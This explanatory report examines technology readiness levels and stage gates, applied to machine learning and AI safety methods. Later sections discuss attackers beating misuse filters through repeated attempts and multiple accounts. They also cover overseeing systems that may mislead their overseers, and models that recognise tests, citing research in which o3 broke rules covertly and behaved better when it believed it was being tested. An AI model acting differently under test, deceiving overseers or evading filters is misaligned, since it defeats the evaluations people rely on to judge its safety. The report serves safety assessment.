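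| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

Comparing these four products cannot isolate the effect of maturity. Both failures were weapons and both successes were commercial products, so they also differed in ambition, customers and funding. GAO notes that changes to the Comanche's scope, budget and pace contributed to its problems. The 1999 study also found that the successful products were managed differently, with a research organisation rather than the product's manager responsible for maturing the technology. If the technology was not ready, managers could wait or lower the requirements enough to use something already proven.

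The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which combined 14 weapon systems with an information network, shows how far a project can go without mature technology. In March 2008 GAO reported that 42 of the programme's 44 critical technologies were still immature, although the Army had spent five years and $12 billion and was halfway through the development schedule and budget. The government cancelled the programme in 2011. GAO also blames its cost, the Army's buying strategy and weak oversight, so more mature technology might not have saved it.

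Statistical studies support the link between low maturity and delay. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared the planned and actual durations of 28 NASA programmes. The average overrun was 78 per cent for programmes that started at level 4, 57 per cent at level 5, 20 per cent at level 6, 19 per cent at level 7 and 7 per cent at level 8. From these figures they calculated that managers starting a programme at level 6 should add 43 per cent to their estimate for an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time. An estimate of 40 months would become 57.

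Dubos and colleagues also fitted a curve to the average delay at each of the five levels, which explained 94 per cent of the variation between those averages. Averaging removes the differences between programmes at the same level, which were large. At every level, including 4, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. Conrow (2011) disputed several of their claims in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*. According to El-Khoury and Kenley, Conrow's own analysis of NASA data from the same source explained only 26 per cent of the variation in schedule changes. A planner can therefore treat a low level as a good reason to expect delay, but can't use it to forecast how long the delay will be.

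Kamp and Malalla also found a link between maturity and schedule changes in 151 observations of 48 American defence programmes. However, programmes rarely publish their readiness levels, so Kamp and Malalla had to estimate them from the tests each programme had completed. They treat missed dates as a sign of immaturity, but a programme that is late for another reason, such as a budget cut, will also have completed fewer tests.

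### Why averages mislead

Suppose a tap has five critical parts, at levels 8, 8, 7, 7 and 3, and the part at level 3 is the software that recognises training. The average is 6.6, which looks high enough to start full development, but inspectors cannot use the tap until the software works. The levels are also only ranks, so it makes no sense to average them. El-Khoury and Kenley point out that the letters A to I would carry the same information.

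Dubos and colleagues used a cost-weighted average and rounded it down. They argued that a part with a small share of the budget is probably either unimportant or already mature, so it is unlikely to delay the schedule. That may be true of many spacecraft parts, but the argument would fail for the tap if the software were cheap. If the software took 5 per cent of the budget and the other parts shared the rest equally, the weighted average would be about 7.3, which rounds down to 7.

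Spacing the levels more realistically does not solve the problem either. Conrow asked experts to compare the maturity of every pair of levels and used their answers to build a new scale, on which a technology at level *n* scores 0.346 + 0.012*n*³. The gaps between levels grow towards the top, with level 3 scoring 0.7, level 7 scoring 4.5 and level 8 scoring 6.5. The tap's five parts average 4.5 on this scale, the same as a single part at level 7, which makes the tap look even more mature than the simple average did.

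The lowest level is a better summary, since the system has to wait for every essential part. But the least mature part may not be the last to finish. The software could need only four more months while a factory takes a year to produce the level 8 casings, leaving the software eight months of float. El-Khoury and Kenley therefore recommend looking at how the parts fit into the project, including its critical path. A planner can list each part's level next to its place in the network instead of using a single number.

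### Parts that do not work together

Two parts can each reach level 8 and still fail when connected. In the defence programmes that Kamp and Malalla studied, integration problems were an important cause of delay even in mature systems. Engineers have therefore proposed integration readiness levels, which grade the connection between two parts, from identifying what must pass between them to proving the link in operation. A system readiness level combines these grades with the readiness levels of the parts.

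In a common version of the calculation, both scales run from 1 to 9, and each part's connection with itself counts as 9. To score a part, the planner multiplies the readiness level of that part, and of every part connected to it, by the level of the connection. The planner then averages these products and divides by 81 to get a score between 0 and 1. The system's score is the average of its parts' scores.

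Suppose the tap's copying unit and its software are both at level 8, but their connection is only at level 3. Each part scores (9 × 8 + 3 × 8)/2, or 48, and dividing by 81 gives a system readiness of 0.59. If both parts were at level 6 and their connection at level 7, each would score (9 × 6 + 7 × 6)/2, which is also 48. The two taps have the same system readiness, even though the first needs a working connection between two good parts and the second mostly needs better parts.

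The calculation has the same fault as averaging, because it multiplies and adds ranks. El-Khoury and Kenley also object that it ignores how critical each part is. They still prefer it to a plain average when a single figure is required, because it at least accounts for the connections.

A simpler remedy is to assess the whole tap as well as its parts. Levels 6 to 9 already require a working system, so a tap whose parts cannot communicate would not reach level 6, however high the parts are rated.

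### The effort still needed, and levels that fall

A readiness level shows what engineers have achieved but doesn't measure how hard the next step will be. ECSS (2017), a handbook of European space standards, describes the scale as a way to assess maturity rather than a method for developing technology.

GAO describes two supplements to readiness levels that assess the remaining work. The Research and Development Degree of Difficulty rates, on a scale of 1 to 5, how hard it will be to reach the desired level. The Advancement Degree of Difficulty identifies the work needed to reach the next level and estimates its cost, duration and likelihood of failure. Both are more useful to a scheduler than the level itself, but they depend on judgement about work nobody has done yet.

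Planners can also look at how long similar technologies took to develop. Schendt (2022), in *Using TRLs to Predict the Future*, uses past dates to simulate schedules for American nuclear weapons programmes. El-Khoury and Kenley tested whether a technology's progress through earlier levels helped to predict its progress through later ones, and their best method reduced the typical forecasting error by about 15 per cent. They warn that this improvement might have been luck, because they studied only 19 technologies. Anyone scheduling a new kind of device, such as a network tap, would have even fewer comparable cases.

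A technology's level can also fall when its use changes. A tap that had reached level 9 in one country's data centres might drop to level 4 or 5 if another country used faster chips or had more skilled cheats. People can easily miss this when they know a technology well. The US Army failed to identify all the critical technologies in the Crusader, an artillery system it designed in the 1990s, partly because it had long experience with some of them. GAO warns managers to reassess proven technology whenever its form, function or surroundings change.

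Heder (2017) argues that technology readiness levels lost much of their concreteness when they spread beyond space programmes, and that every field should adapt them before use. A spacecraft engineer knows roughly what "space environment" means, but a European official comparing a medical device with a battery has no such shared reference. Heder expects that without guides for each discipline, the levels will confuse people and encourage applicants for EU research money to abuse them.

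## Readiness levels for machine learning and for safety methods

Machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, now has guides of the kind Heder asked for. The most detailed is *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022), which developed an earlier proposal, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020). Several of the 2022 authors had worked with NASA. They wanted to keep the rigour of spacecraft engineering but thought NASA's full process excessive for most software.

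A machine learning model can fail without any part breaking, because its performance depends on data that may change after engineers finish testing. For example, if a supplier changes a file format, the model's predictions may get worse while the software seems to run normally.

### Ten levels, each with a review

Lavin and colleagues' scale runs from 0 to 9. At the end of each level, reviewers either move the technology to the next level or list the work that remains.

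| Level | Work | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Researchers study the literature and work out the mathematics | The head of the team checks the reasoning and the idea's possible value |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | They run small experiments on sample or artificial data | Fellow researchers check scientific rigour |
| 2. Proof of principle | They test the method in simulated conditions and write down requirements, with a way to check each | Reviewers check that the results support earlier claims and are reproducible |
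| 3. System development | The team turns research code into a sound prototype | Engineers join the panel to check software practice |
| 4. Proof of concept | The team tries the method on real data from a possible use | Reviewers check its usefulness, data quality, security and privacy |
| 5. Capability | Researchers hand the technology over to a mixed team that builds it into a larger process | Reviewers confirm that the checks set at level 2 are complete and agree product requirements |
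| 6. Application | Engineers write product-quality code and test it on altered data | Reviewers check code, ethics and legal compliance |
| 7. Integration | Engineers connect the product to existing systems and test critical scenarios | Reviewers check the data supply, the tests and ethics |
| 8. Mission-ready | The final version runs under expected conditions | All interested parties go through every requirement and decide whether to deploy |
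| 9. Deployment | The team monitors, retrains and updates the system | Owners repeat the review at regular intervals |

The machine learning readiness levels defined by Lavin and colleagues do not match NASA's. A method reaches level 4 on their scale by working on real data, which corresponds roughly to NASA's level 5, so a planner who mixes the scales could misjudge a technology by a whole level. Lavin and colleagues give a system the level of its least mature part, which avoids the problems with averaging the levels of its parts.

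Under the framework, level 5 should be difficult to pass, because passing it commits resources to turning the technology into a product. Many companies take a model that somebody else has trained, adjust it on their own data and deploy it, in effect skipping levels 5 to 7. The framework allows a project that uses proven methods to start at level 3 or 4, but not to skip any later level.

### The card and the planned returns

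Each technology has a record called a TRL Card, which lists its owners and reviewers, its current level, and the versions of its code, model and data. The card also records what the developers know but might not think to tell anyone, such as the model's assumptions, biases in the data and unusual cases where the model fails. It gets longer at each level, so a product manager who joins at level 4 can see what the researchers assumed.

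Each requirement also gets a risk score, the probability of failure multiplied by the component's value on a scale from 1 to 10. This score works poorly for catastrophes, because a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a component with a value of 10 scores 0.01, while a one-in-ten chance of losing one with a value of 1 scores 0.1. If the first failure could kill people, the team would need a separate limit on it.

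Lavin and colleagues expect technologies to move down the scale as well as up, and call the downward moves switchbacks. A discovery switchback happens when engineers find an unexpected gap, for example that a vision model works only with a camera the product won't have. A review switchback happens when a panel sends a component back, often because business priorities have changed. Embedded switchbacks are built into the process. One returns a proof of concept from level 4 to level 2 for more research. Another applies to deployed systems, and the paper describes it both as a return from level 9 to level 4 and as a rule that any change to a deployed version must go back to level 7 or earlier. In either case, the component has to pass the reviews again.

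### A meteor detector on its way up

One of the paper's cases is a NASA project that uses hundreds of security cameras to record meteors. Scientists used to collect the hard disks and decide by hand whether each streak of light was a meteor. In 2017 a team began to automate this.

At level 1, the team explored the recordings and learned how meteors differ from clouds, aircraft lights and the eyes of cats looking into the cameras. At levels 2 and 3, it built a rough version of the whole system before improving the parts. At level 4, it trained models on real recordings, and a panel of researchers, engineers, product managers and scientists helped it handle the imbalance between common and rare objects. At level 5, the team opened a website where people could check the model's detections, and users' daily comments guided the work at level 6. At level 7, engineers connected the model to a camera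 system that other groups had started years earlier.

At level 8, the team tried a technique for learning from the project's large store of unlabelled recordings. Test scores rose slightly, but the team sent the technique back to level 7 for the next version so that it would not delay the rest. The system at level 9 still needs monitoring because it can mistake fireflies in Australia and New Zealand for meteors. The model can send doubtful cases to scientists.

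The camera network has since grown sixfold and discovered ten new meteor showers. The cameras and the automation achieved this, and nobody knows how the project would have gone without the levels. Lavin and colleagues say the team would probably have missed its solutions to the data imbalance without the mixed panel, but that is their own judgement. They also supplied all five of the paper's cases, and they call the framework "industry-hardened" without comparing projects that used it with projects that did not.

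They have better evidence that the problem is real, citing a review of 2,122 studies that applied machine learning to COVID-19. The review found none of the models fit for clinical use because of flawed methods or bias. ORNL, a US national laboratory, cites the levels in its own account of software maturity, which shows that others have noticed the framework but not that it works.

### Grading by generality, by dimension and by cap

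A 2020 report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez-Plumed, Gomez Gutierrez and Hernandez-Orallo), keeps the nine original levels but plots each technology's readiness against how general its task is. For example, a bus that drives itself along one mapped route could be near level 9 while a car that drives itself anywhere, in any weather, is still at level 4. In the report's assessments, narrow technologies could reach high levels but general ones could not yet. General-purpose assistants have since come into everyday use, so some of the individual grades are probably out of date, but the method still keeps developers from taking credit for a broad claim when they have proved only a narrow one.

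For military systems, Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose five criteria that a system must meet before full deployment:

- alignment, meaning that it follows its commanders' intentions and legal limits
- justified confidence, meaning that extensive tests support trust in it
- governance, such as monitoring, accountability and a way to switch it off
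- data readiness, meaning that its training data cover the conditions it will face
- human readiness, meaning that its operators know when to rely on it.

A target-recognition model could pass a field trial in clear weather, earning level 7 on the original scale, and then fail in fog. Browne and Bailey would catch this by checking whether the training data included fog. They concede that deciding how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement and that governance can become box-ticking. They set no numerical thresholds, and commanders with an urgent need could still deploy a system that only partly met one criterion. The framework covers narrow military tools, not general AI. A system might meet the alignment criterion by breaking no rules in extensive tests, which is weak evidence of alignment if the system can recognise tests.

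Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merged Lavin's levels, the Joint Research Centre's scheme and an older set of data criteria into one nine-level scale. The level depends mainly on where the technology has worked, from theory through laboratory tests to monitored use. Any of six weaknesses can then cap the level. For example, a project cannot rise above level 4 while the legality of its data is unresolved, however good its results. A project in a regulated field such as medicine cannot rise above level 7 without certification.

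They also built a classifier that applies the scale to a written description. One AI agent judges the evidence, six others each look for one weakness, and ordinary code takes the lowest result as the grade. A final agent can lower the grade but not raise it. They tried the classifier on ten graduate theses from one institution, using one language model.

| Method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
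| Original levels, one AI judgement | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| Joint Research Centre's levels, one AI judgement | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified scale, one AI judgement | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Unified scale, panel of agents | 4.5 | 3–5 |

The panel gave a lower grade than the single judgement in two of the ten cases. In one, a thesis on detecting tomatoes, an agent found a statement that the real test images were unbalanced, which the single judgement had not taken into account. But no experts had graded the theses, so the lower grades may be more cautious without being more accurate. The panel also took about six times as long as the single judgement.

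The caps apply only when a description mentions a weakness, and missing information counts as neutral. That may be reasonable for sorting theses, but a developer seeking approval for a safety method could avoid a cap by omitting the method's weaknesses, so missing evidence should lower the grade for safety claims.

### Scales for governance and alignment methods

The closest published equivalent for safety work is a four-point scale for grading governance mechanisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms that work through chips and other hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, later applied the same scale to 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict what AI models do in use.

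| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms in use-stage study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Currently deployable | A large provider already runs the underlying technology | 15 |
| 2. Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion | 2 |
| 3. Requires research and development | Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
| 4. Speculative | Only an academic concept exists | 1 |

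The best rating is 1, whereas on NASA's scale 1 is the lowest level. Ansari based the ratings mainly on research papers and the published documents of four large providers. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one point on the other two. This suggests the definitions are fairly clear, though seven is a small sample. The time estimates are less reliable because they partly depend on what companies choose to build. For example, Ansari says providers could use existing secure hardware to prove which model produced an answer, but have not made this part of their products.

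The study's treatment of attackers is its most useful part. Ansari defines a rating as "a claim about a mechanism against a named adversary surface" and checks each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of skill with four roles: the developer, the company that runs the model, the ordinary user, and someone who retrains or builds on the model. None of the 20 mechanisms gives adequate protection against a state that runs the model itself. A rating of 1 therefore shows that the technology is in use but doesn't show that it would stop a determined opponent.

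No comparable scale appears to exist for alignment methods. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks how hard the problem might be and which techniques would suffice at each level, but a technique could be sufficient if alignment is easy and still be immature. Other new scales do not grade alignment methods either. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) grades the written instructions that companies give to AI models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how well 24 countries have prepared to govern AI, and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents.

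A planner who wants to grade an alignment method therefore has to adapt a general scale.

### A misuse filter

A misuse filter checks requests to a model, or the model's answers, and blocks those that would help someone do serious harm. On NASA's nine-level readiness scale, a filter reaches level 3 when it separates harmful from harmless text in an experiment and level 4 when it works with a model in the laboratory. Level 5 requires tests in a relevant environment, which for a filter must include skilled people trying to get past it. For level 6, they must attack the whole service, including its account checks. Level 7 requires a trial on live traffic. At level 8, the finished filter meets set limits for missed attacks and wrongly blocked users, and at level 9 it succeeds in sustained use.

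Suppose the filter blocks 98 per cent of a skilled attacker's attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If the provider closes an account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 6 per cent per account, but an attacker with 17 accounts again has a 64 per cent chance. A test of the filter alone, with one attempt per question, would not measure the effects of repeated attempts, account closures or multiple accounts.

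Large providers already run such filters, and Ansari gives output filtering the top readiness rating. But he judges it adequate against only two of the 12 kinds of adversary, partly adequate against five and inadequate against the other five. A provider with good test results could reasonably claim level 8 or 9 against unskilled users of its own service, but may be able to show at most level 5 or 6 against skilled and patient attackers. No level applies against someone who runs their own copy of the model without the filter.

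Level 9 is also harder to prove for a filter than for a meteor detector. Astronomers can check whether a streak was a meteor, but a provider may never learn that someone used an answer to plan an attack. A year without known incidents could mean that the filter worked, that nobody serious tried to get past it, or that misuse went unnoticed.

Attackers also learn, so a filter can suddenly lose much of its value if someone publishes a way around it, whereas a bridge that carries its design load today will probably carry it next month. The filter's grade against skilled attackers should then fall at once, even though neither the filter nor the model has changed, because the provider has to repair the filter and repeat the tests against those attackers.

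### Overseeing systems more able than their overseers

Google DeepMind's plan relies on amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone. In one version, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which answer is right. The principle that judging an argument can be easier than producing the answer is enough for level 1, and a worked-out procedure is enough for level 2.

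Researchers can reach level 3 by setting up the problem on a small scale. For example, they ask people without medical training to supervise a model that knows more medicine than they do, and doctors check whether the supervision led to the right answers. To reach level 4, researchers could combine the parts in a laboratory and use the supervisors' judgements to train a model.

Level 5 requires testing in a relevant environment. Here, that means a system that is more capable than anyone who could check it and that may try to mislead its overseers. Nobody has such a system for the most advanced case, and if one existed, no expert could grade its answers. Spacecraft engineers can test equipment on the ground because they know which conditions matter and can reproduce the vacuum and cold of space in a chamber. Nobody knows which features of a future AI system would make oversight fail, so safety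 researchers cannot be sure that a test includes them.

The alternative is to extrapolate from smaller gaps in ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that overseers choose correctly between two answers 92 per cent of the time when the system is one step more able than they are, 85 per cent at two steps and 74 per cent at three. A straight line fitted to these results predicts about 57 per cent at five steps. If each drop is instead four points larger than the one before, as it is in these results, the prediction is 40 per cent, which is worse than guessing and would mean that the system was misleading its overseers. Three results are too few to show which prediction is right.

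Amplified oversight therefore belongs at level 3 or 4 for systems well beyond human ability, though it could reach level 9 for summarising documents that people can read for themselves. The Joint Research Centre's charts would show both grades, while the rules of Vasquez and colleagues would allow only the lower one for the broad claim. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people make systematic mistakes when they judge safety research, which is a reason not to assume that success on easily checked tasks will carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

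### New models and tests they can recognise

A safety method can also lose its grade when the model changes. The rule is that any change to a deployed version must go back to at least level 7. If the checks from level 7 to level 9 take six months and the developer releases a new model every four, the safety method never returns to level 9 before the next model arrives. If automated tests cut the checks to one month, it spends three months out of every four at level 9. But those tests check for faults engineers already know about, and the new model may have others.

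Even a test on the right model can mislead if the model detects the test and behaves differently. Researchers call the ability to detect tests evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models could sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test does not by itself change a model's behaviour, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence that it can. The training cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and experiments showed that this belief made them behave better, so it may explain part of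 the improvement.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Older results may therefore understate the problem in newer models.

Suppose a model breaks rules in 2 per cent of the tasks it classifies as real and 0.1 per cent of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 80 per cent of tests, testers will measure a rule-breaking rate of about 0.5 per cent. If it misclassifies 5 per cent of real tasks as tests, the rate in use will be about 1.9 per cent, almost four times as high. Running more tests would make the measured rate more precise but would not reduce this gap.

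A test environment that the model can recognise therefore doesn't count as a relevant environment when assigning a readiness level, however realistic it looks to people. Engineers can reduce the problem with what Lavin and colleagues call shadow mode, in which a new model receives real inputs but its answers have no effect. Shadow mode is easier to use with a model that sorts images than with an agent that needs to see the results of its actions. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Ansari gives this monitoring the top readiness rating, while his second rater placed it one step lower, and he notes that the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

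### What a usable grade has to name

A bare "level 8" for a safety method leaves out most of what a decision-maker needs. The grade should also name the class of model, the threat, the test conditions and the date or event that ends it. With invented details, grades for the two methods might look like this:

| | Misuse filter | Amplified oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Level 8 | Level 4 |
| Model class | One named model, on its developer's own service | Models that know more than their overseers but less than available experts |
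| Threat | Users without specialist skills who seek help with biological weapons | Wrong answers that sound convincing, but no deliberate deception |
| Test conditions | Forty outside testers attack the full service for six weeks, using new accounts | Non-specialists supervise medical answers, and doctors mark the results |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if the model or filter changes or someone publishes a bypass | Six months, or sooner if a new model exceeds the tested gap in ability |

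A plan that relies on the filter against expert attackers, or on the oversight method for superhuman AI, would need a separate grade for that use. A developer could grade the filter by hiring better attackers to test it. The oversight method can't be tested for this use until someone has built a system too capable for people to check, so the plan must have other ways to contain that system ready before the test begins.

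## How a stage gate works and what makes it fail

A readiness grade records how well a safety method has performed in tests, but someone still has to decide at a stage gate whether that performance is good enough for the project to continue.

### The parts of a gate

*Stage-Gate®* (Cooper, 2026) describes three components of a gate. The deliverables are what the team must bring, such as test results and a plan for the next phase. The criteria are the standards for judging the project, including whether it is ready and still worth doing. The output is a decision, along with the money and staff for the next phase and the date of the next gate. Gatekeepers, usually senior managers who control those resources, make the decision. The company names the gatekeepers and specifies the deliverables in advance.

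For the release of an AI model, the deliverables might include complete results from a trial in which outside specialists try to get the model's help with a biological weapon. One criterion might be that the specialists succeed in no more than 2 of 1,000 attempts. *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) lists the usual outcomes of a gate, and the table adds invented examples.

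| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The next phase starts, with the resources it needs | The company releases the model |
| Hold | The project passes but has to wait | The security team is busy for two months |
| Redo | Deliverables are missing or poor | The specialists made only 200 attempts |
| Stop | All work and spending end | The model fails and nobody knows how to fix it |

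Some companies add a conditional go, which lets work continue if the team agrees to meet a requirement later. This only makes sense if someone can still stop the project when the team doesn't meet it. A conditional go can therefore make sense for releasing a model that runs on the company's own servers, since the company can withdraw it, but not for releasing one that people can download, since the company can't recall their copies.

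Work needs approval to continue past a gate, whereas after a status meeting it continues unless someone objects. A gate also differs from a test, which produces evidence but doesn't settle what to do about it. A model could fail the bioweapons test and still be released to fifty vetted vaccine researchers, or pass every test and have to wait because thieves could easily copy it.

### Cooper's stages and his later revisions

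In Cooper's scheme, a new product starts as an idea and goes through five stages, with a gate before each: concept, business case, development, testing and launch. Spending rises from one stage to the next, so the company can learn cheaply before it commits large sums. Suppose a €20 million project has a one-in-four chance of earning €60 million. A company that went straight ahead would lose €5 million on average. If a €1 million study could first show whether the project would succeed, the company would gain €9 million on average, but only if it stopped the project whenever the study showed it would fail.

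The standard criteria are commercial. Stage-Gate International's *What is the Stage-Gate® Discovery-to-Launch Process?* lists six: strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with the company's strengths, and financial reward and risk. None directly concerns harm to outsiders, so a safety gate needs its own criteria.

Cooper says that real projects circle back within stages and often between them, and newer versions of the scheme borrow short cycles of building and testing from software development. Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, go further. They want gatekeepers to give a conditional go, followed by quick tests, unless there is a good reason not to proceed. They complain that gates have often become rituals, with teams rehearsing presentations when they could be learning from customers. They also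 cite a finding that only 30 per cent of the projects companies approve for development succeed in the market.

Cooper and Zhao accept that easy approval can produce what critics call a "perpetual-go machine", in which a project moves from one short cycle to the next without anyone reconsidering it. They propose dynamic gates, where gatekeepers watch live figures on a dashboard and call a review as soon as they worsen. They could not find a dashboard that did this for product development.

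Approval by default may suit a company that loses more by missing a good product than by launching a bad one. It would be dangerous for a model that could do irreversible harm. In that case, the team should have to show that continuing is safe. Dynamic gates would be more useful for AI safety. A developer could call a review during training, as soon as a model exceeded the forecast for a dangerous ability.

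### What a pass means

A model that passes a gate may still be unsafe. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 candidate models are unsafe, and that the review catches 70 per cent of them and wrongly stops 10 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe models | Safe models | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Pass one review | 30 | 810 | 3.6% |
| Also pass a second, independent review | 9 | 729 | 1.2% |
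| Also pass a repeat of the same tests | About 30 | About 810 | About 3.6% |

The second review cuts the unsafe share to a third only if it is as good as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first review's. Hiring a different company to run it does not guarantee this. If a model behaves well because it recognises the tests, two teams that use similar tests will both pass it.

How much assurance a pass gives also depends on the share of candidate models that are unsafe. If half were unsafe, 25 per cent of the models that passed the first review would be unsafe, even though the review was just as accurate. If a developer's new models are unsafe more often than its old ones, passing the same gate therefore gives less assurance.

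Repeated attempts weaken a gate too. If the review's mistakes are random and a team may submit the same model up to three times, an unsafe model has a 66 per cent chance of passing at least once, and the unsafe share of passing models rises from 3.6 to 6.8 per cent. When a team resubmits a model, the deciders should therefore ask what the team has changed and look at the results of every attempt.

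The first review stops more safe models (90) than unsafe ones (70), but leaving aside the cost of the review itself, it is still worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model does at least 1.3 times as much damage as stopping a safe one (90 divided by 70). The independent second review stops another 81 safe models and 21 unsafe ones, so releasing an unsafe model would have to do about four times as much damage as stopping a safe one. Both reviews would easily be worthwhile for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, but neither might be for a model that could at worst give bad restaurant advice.

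### What studies of companies found

Cooper and Edgett surveyed 211 businesses and visited five with practices they considered superb. They identified the best and worst performers from each business's rating of its own new-product results on three scales. Among the best, 90 per cent had a clearly defined development process, compared with 44 per cent of the worst, and 85 per cent had specific criteria for continuing or stopping, compared with about a quarter of the worst. In about half of all the businesses, gate meetings did not produce decisions.

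These results show that successful businesses tend to use gates, but the gates may not be the reason for their success. A manager who is pleased with the business's results may describe its process more favourably. The best group contained at most 27 businesses. Cooper and Edgett also headed the institute that helped run the study and owned the Stage-Gate trademark.

In a survey of 120 projects that used stage gates, Sethi and Iqbal (2008), *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*, found that projects were less flexible when managers repeatedly and strictly enforced objective criteria. Inflexible projects were more likely to fail to learn, especially where technology was changing fast, and novel products did worse in the market when this happened. Conditional approval did not reduce the harm. This is a reason for caution about Cooper and Zhao's proposal,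 but it doesn't test the proposal because they would combine conditional approval with rapid experiments.

Sethi and Iqbal's survey can't prove that strictness caused the failures, and it compared strict gates with looser ones rather than with no gates. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development*, a survey of 72 engineering managers in the car industry, suggests that companies can adapt the process to make it more efficient without significantly sacrificing novelty.

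Sethi and Iqbal's findings concern sales, but the mechanism they describe could also affect safety. Frontier AI is novel and changes fast, so a strict gate could keep testing for old dangers and miss a new one. Developers can reduce this risk by revising the criteria between models and keeping them fixed while a model is under review. Reviewers should also be able to stop a model over a serious danger that the criteria don't cover.

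### The balloon that never flew

The SPICE project shows how a gate can work on research whose main risks lie in what it might lead to. In 2010 British research councils funded SPICE to study whether particles sprayed high into the atmosphere could cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. Most of the work was computer modelling and laboratory research, but the engineers also wanted to raise a one-kilometre hose with a balloon and pump about 150 litres of water through it. Parkhill and Pidgeon, who reported on public views of the project, write that the main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), took peer reviewers' advice and withheld the money for this test until the project passed a stage gate.

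Durham University's *Governing science and technology responsibly* describes the gate. The panel, chaired by Phil Macnaghten, a Durham researcher who studied public concerns about new technologies, had five criteria. One required a plan for managing the risks if the equipment malfunctioned. The others asked the team to consider the purposes and possible effects of the research and discuss them with the public and other interested groups. In June 2011 the panel asked for more work on three of the five: a plan for informing public debate, a review of the risks and uncertainties of reflecting sunlight, and broader consultation.

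In September the team announced that the test would take place within a few months. Fifty campaign groups signed a letter demanding its cancellation, and EPSRC delayed it so that the team could do the extra work. The team called the test off in May 2012.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*, the lead scientist, Matt Watson, gave three reasons for not launching the balloon. First, no international agreement governed such research, and he thought the test was somewhat premature, although many colleagues disagreed. Second, there was a patent application for the delivery technology, which the project team had learned about only a year into the project. Third, discussing these issues would take time, and the test would become less useful as the project neared its end, so postponing it would in practice have meant cancelling it. Hugh Hunt, an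 engineer on the team, said they were fed up with waiting for EPSRC's approval.

Cressey reports in *Canceled* that Hunt was one of the two applicants for the patent. The other, Peter Davidson, had been an adviser at the workshop where the project began. Davidson said EPSRC knew he might have intellectual property, and Cressey reports no suggestion that anyone acted improperly. British funders already required applicants and assessors to declare possible conflicts of interest, but the rest of the team still found out late.

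Durham University attributes the withdrawal of the test to its researchers' framework, on which the panel based most of its criteria. The university made this claim in a submission to a national assessment of research impact, where it had an interest in showing influence. The gate contributed to the delay, but the panel never decided to stop the test. Because the test was losing value as the project went on, a long delay had much the same effect as stopping it. When waiting reduces the value of the work, decision-makers should set a deadline for the final decision.

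It is harder to say whether the gate was too strict. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) found that scientists generally agreed the test itself was not particularly risky. The argument was about its purpose and what might follow. In a public consultation that Pidgeon (2013) describes, almost all participants would have allowed the test, but very few were comfortable with using the particles. A gate that covered only physical safety would probably have let the test go ahead without addressing most people's main concern. The funder could instead have approved this test and required a new gate before any larger test. REF's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles* proposes a similar approach, in which researchers would answer to the same five principles at every gate.

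### Signs that a gate is failing

The easiest warning sign to notice is that the gate never stops a candidate. The review in the numerical example stops 16 per cent of candidates, so the chance that 20 independent candidates in a row would all pass is only about 3 per cent. A long run of passes doesn't prove that the gate is weak, because teams may fix or withdraw poor candidates before the review. An auditor should therefore ask for records of withdrawals, delays and changes as well as refusals.

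Writing or changing the criteria after seeing the results is also a bad sign, and is most tempting when a launch date is close. Suppose an unsafe model takes five independent tests, each of which would catch 70 per cent of unsafe models. The model has about a 0.2 per cent chance of passing all five, but an 83 per cent chance of passing at least one, which is enough if the company can decide afterwards which single test counts. Publishing the criteria beforehand, or giving them to an outsider, makes such changes visible.

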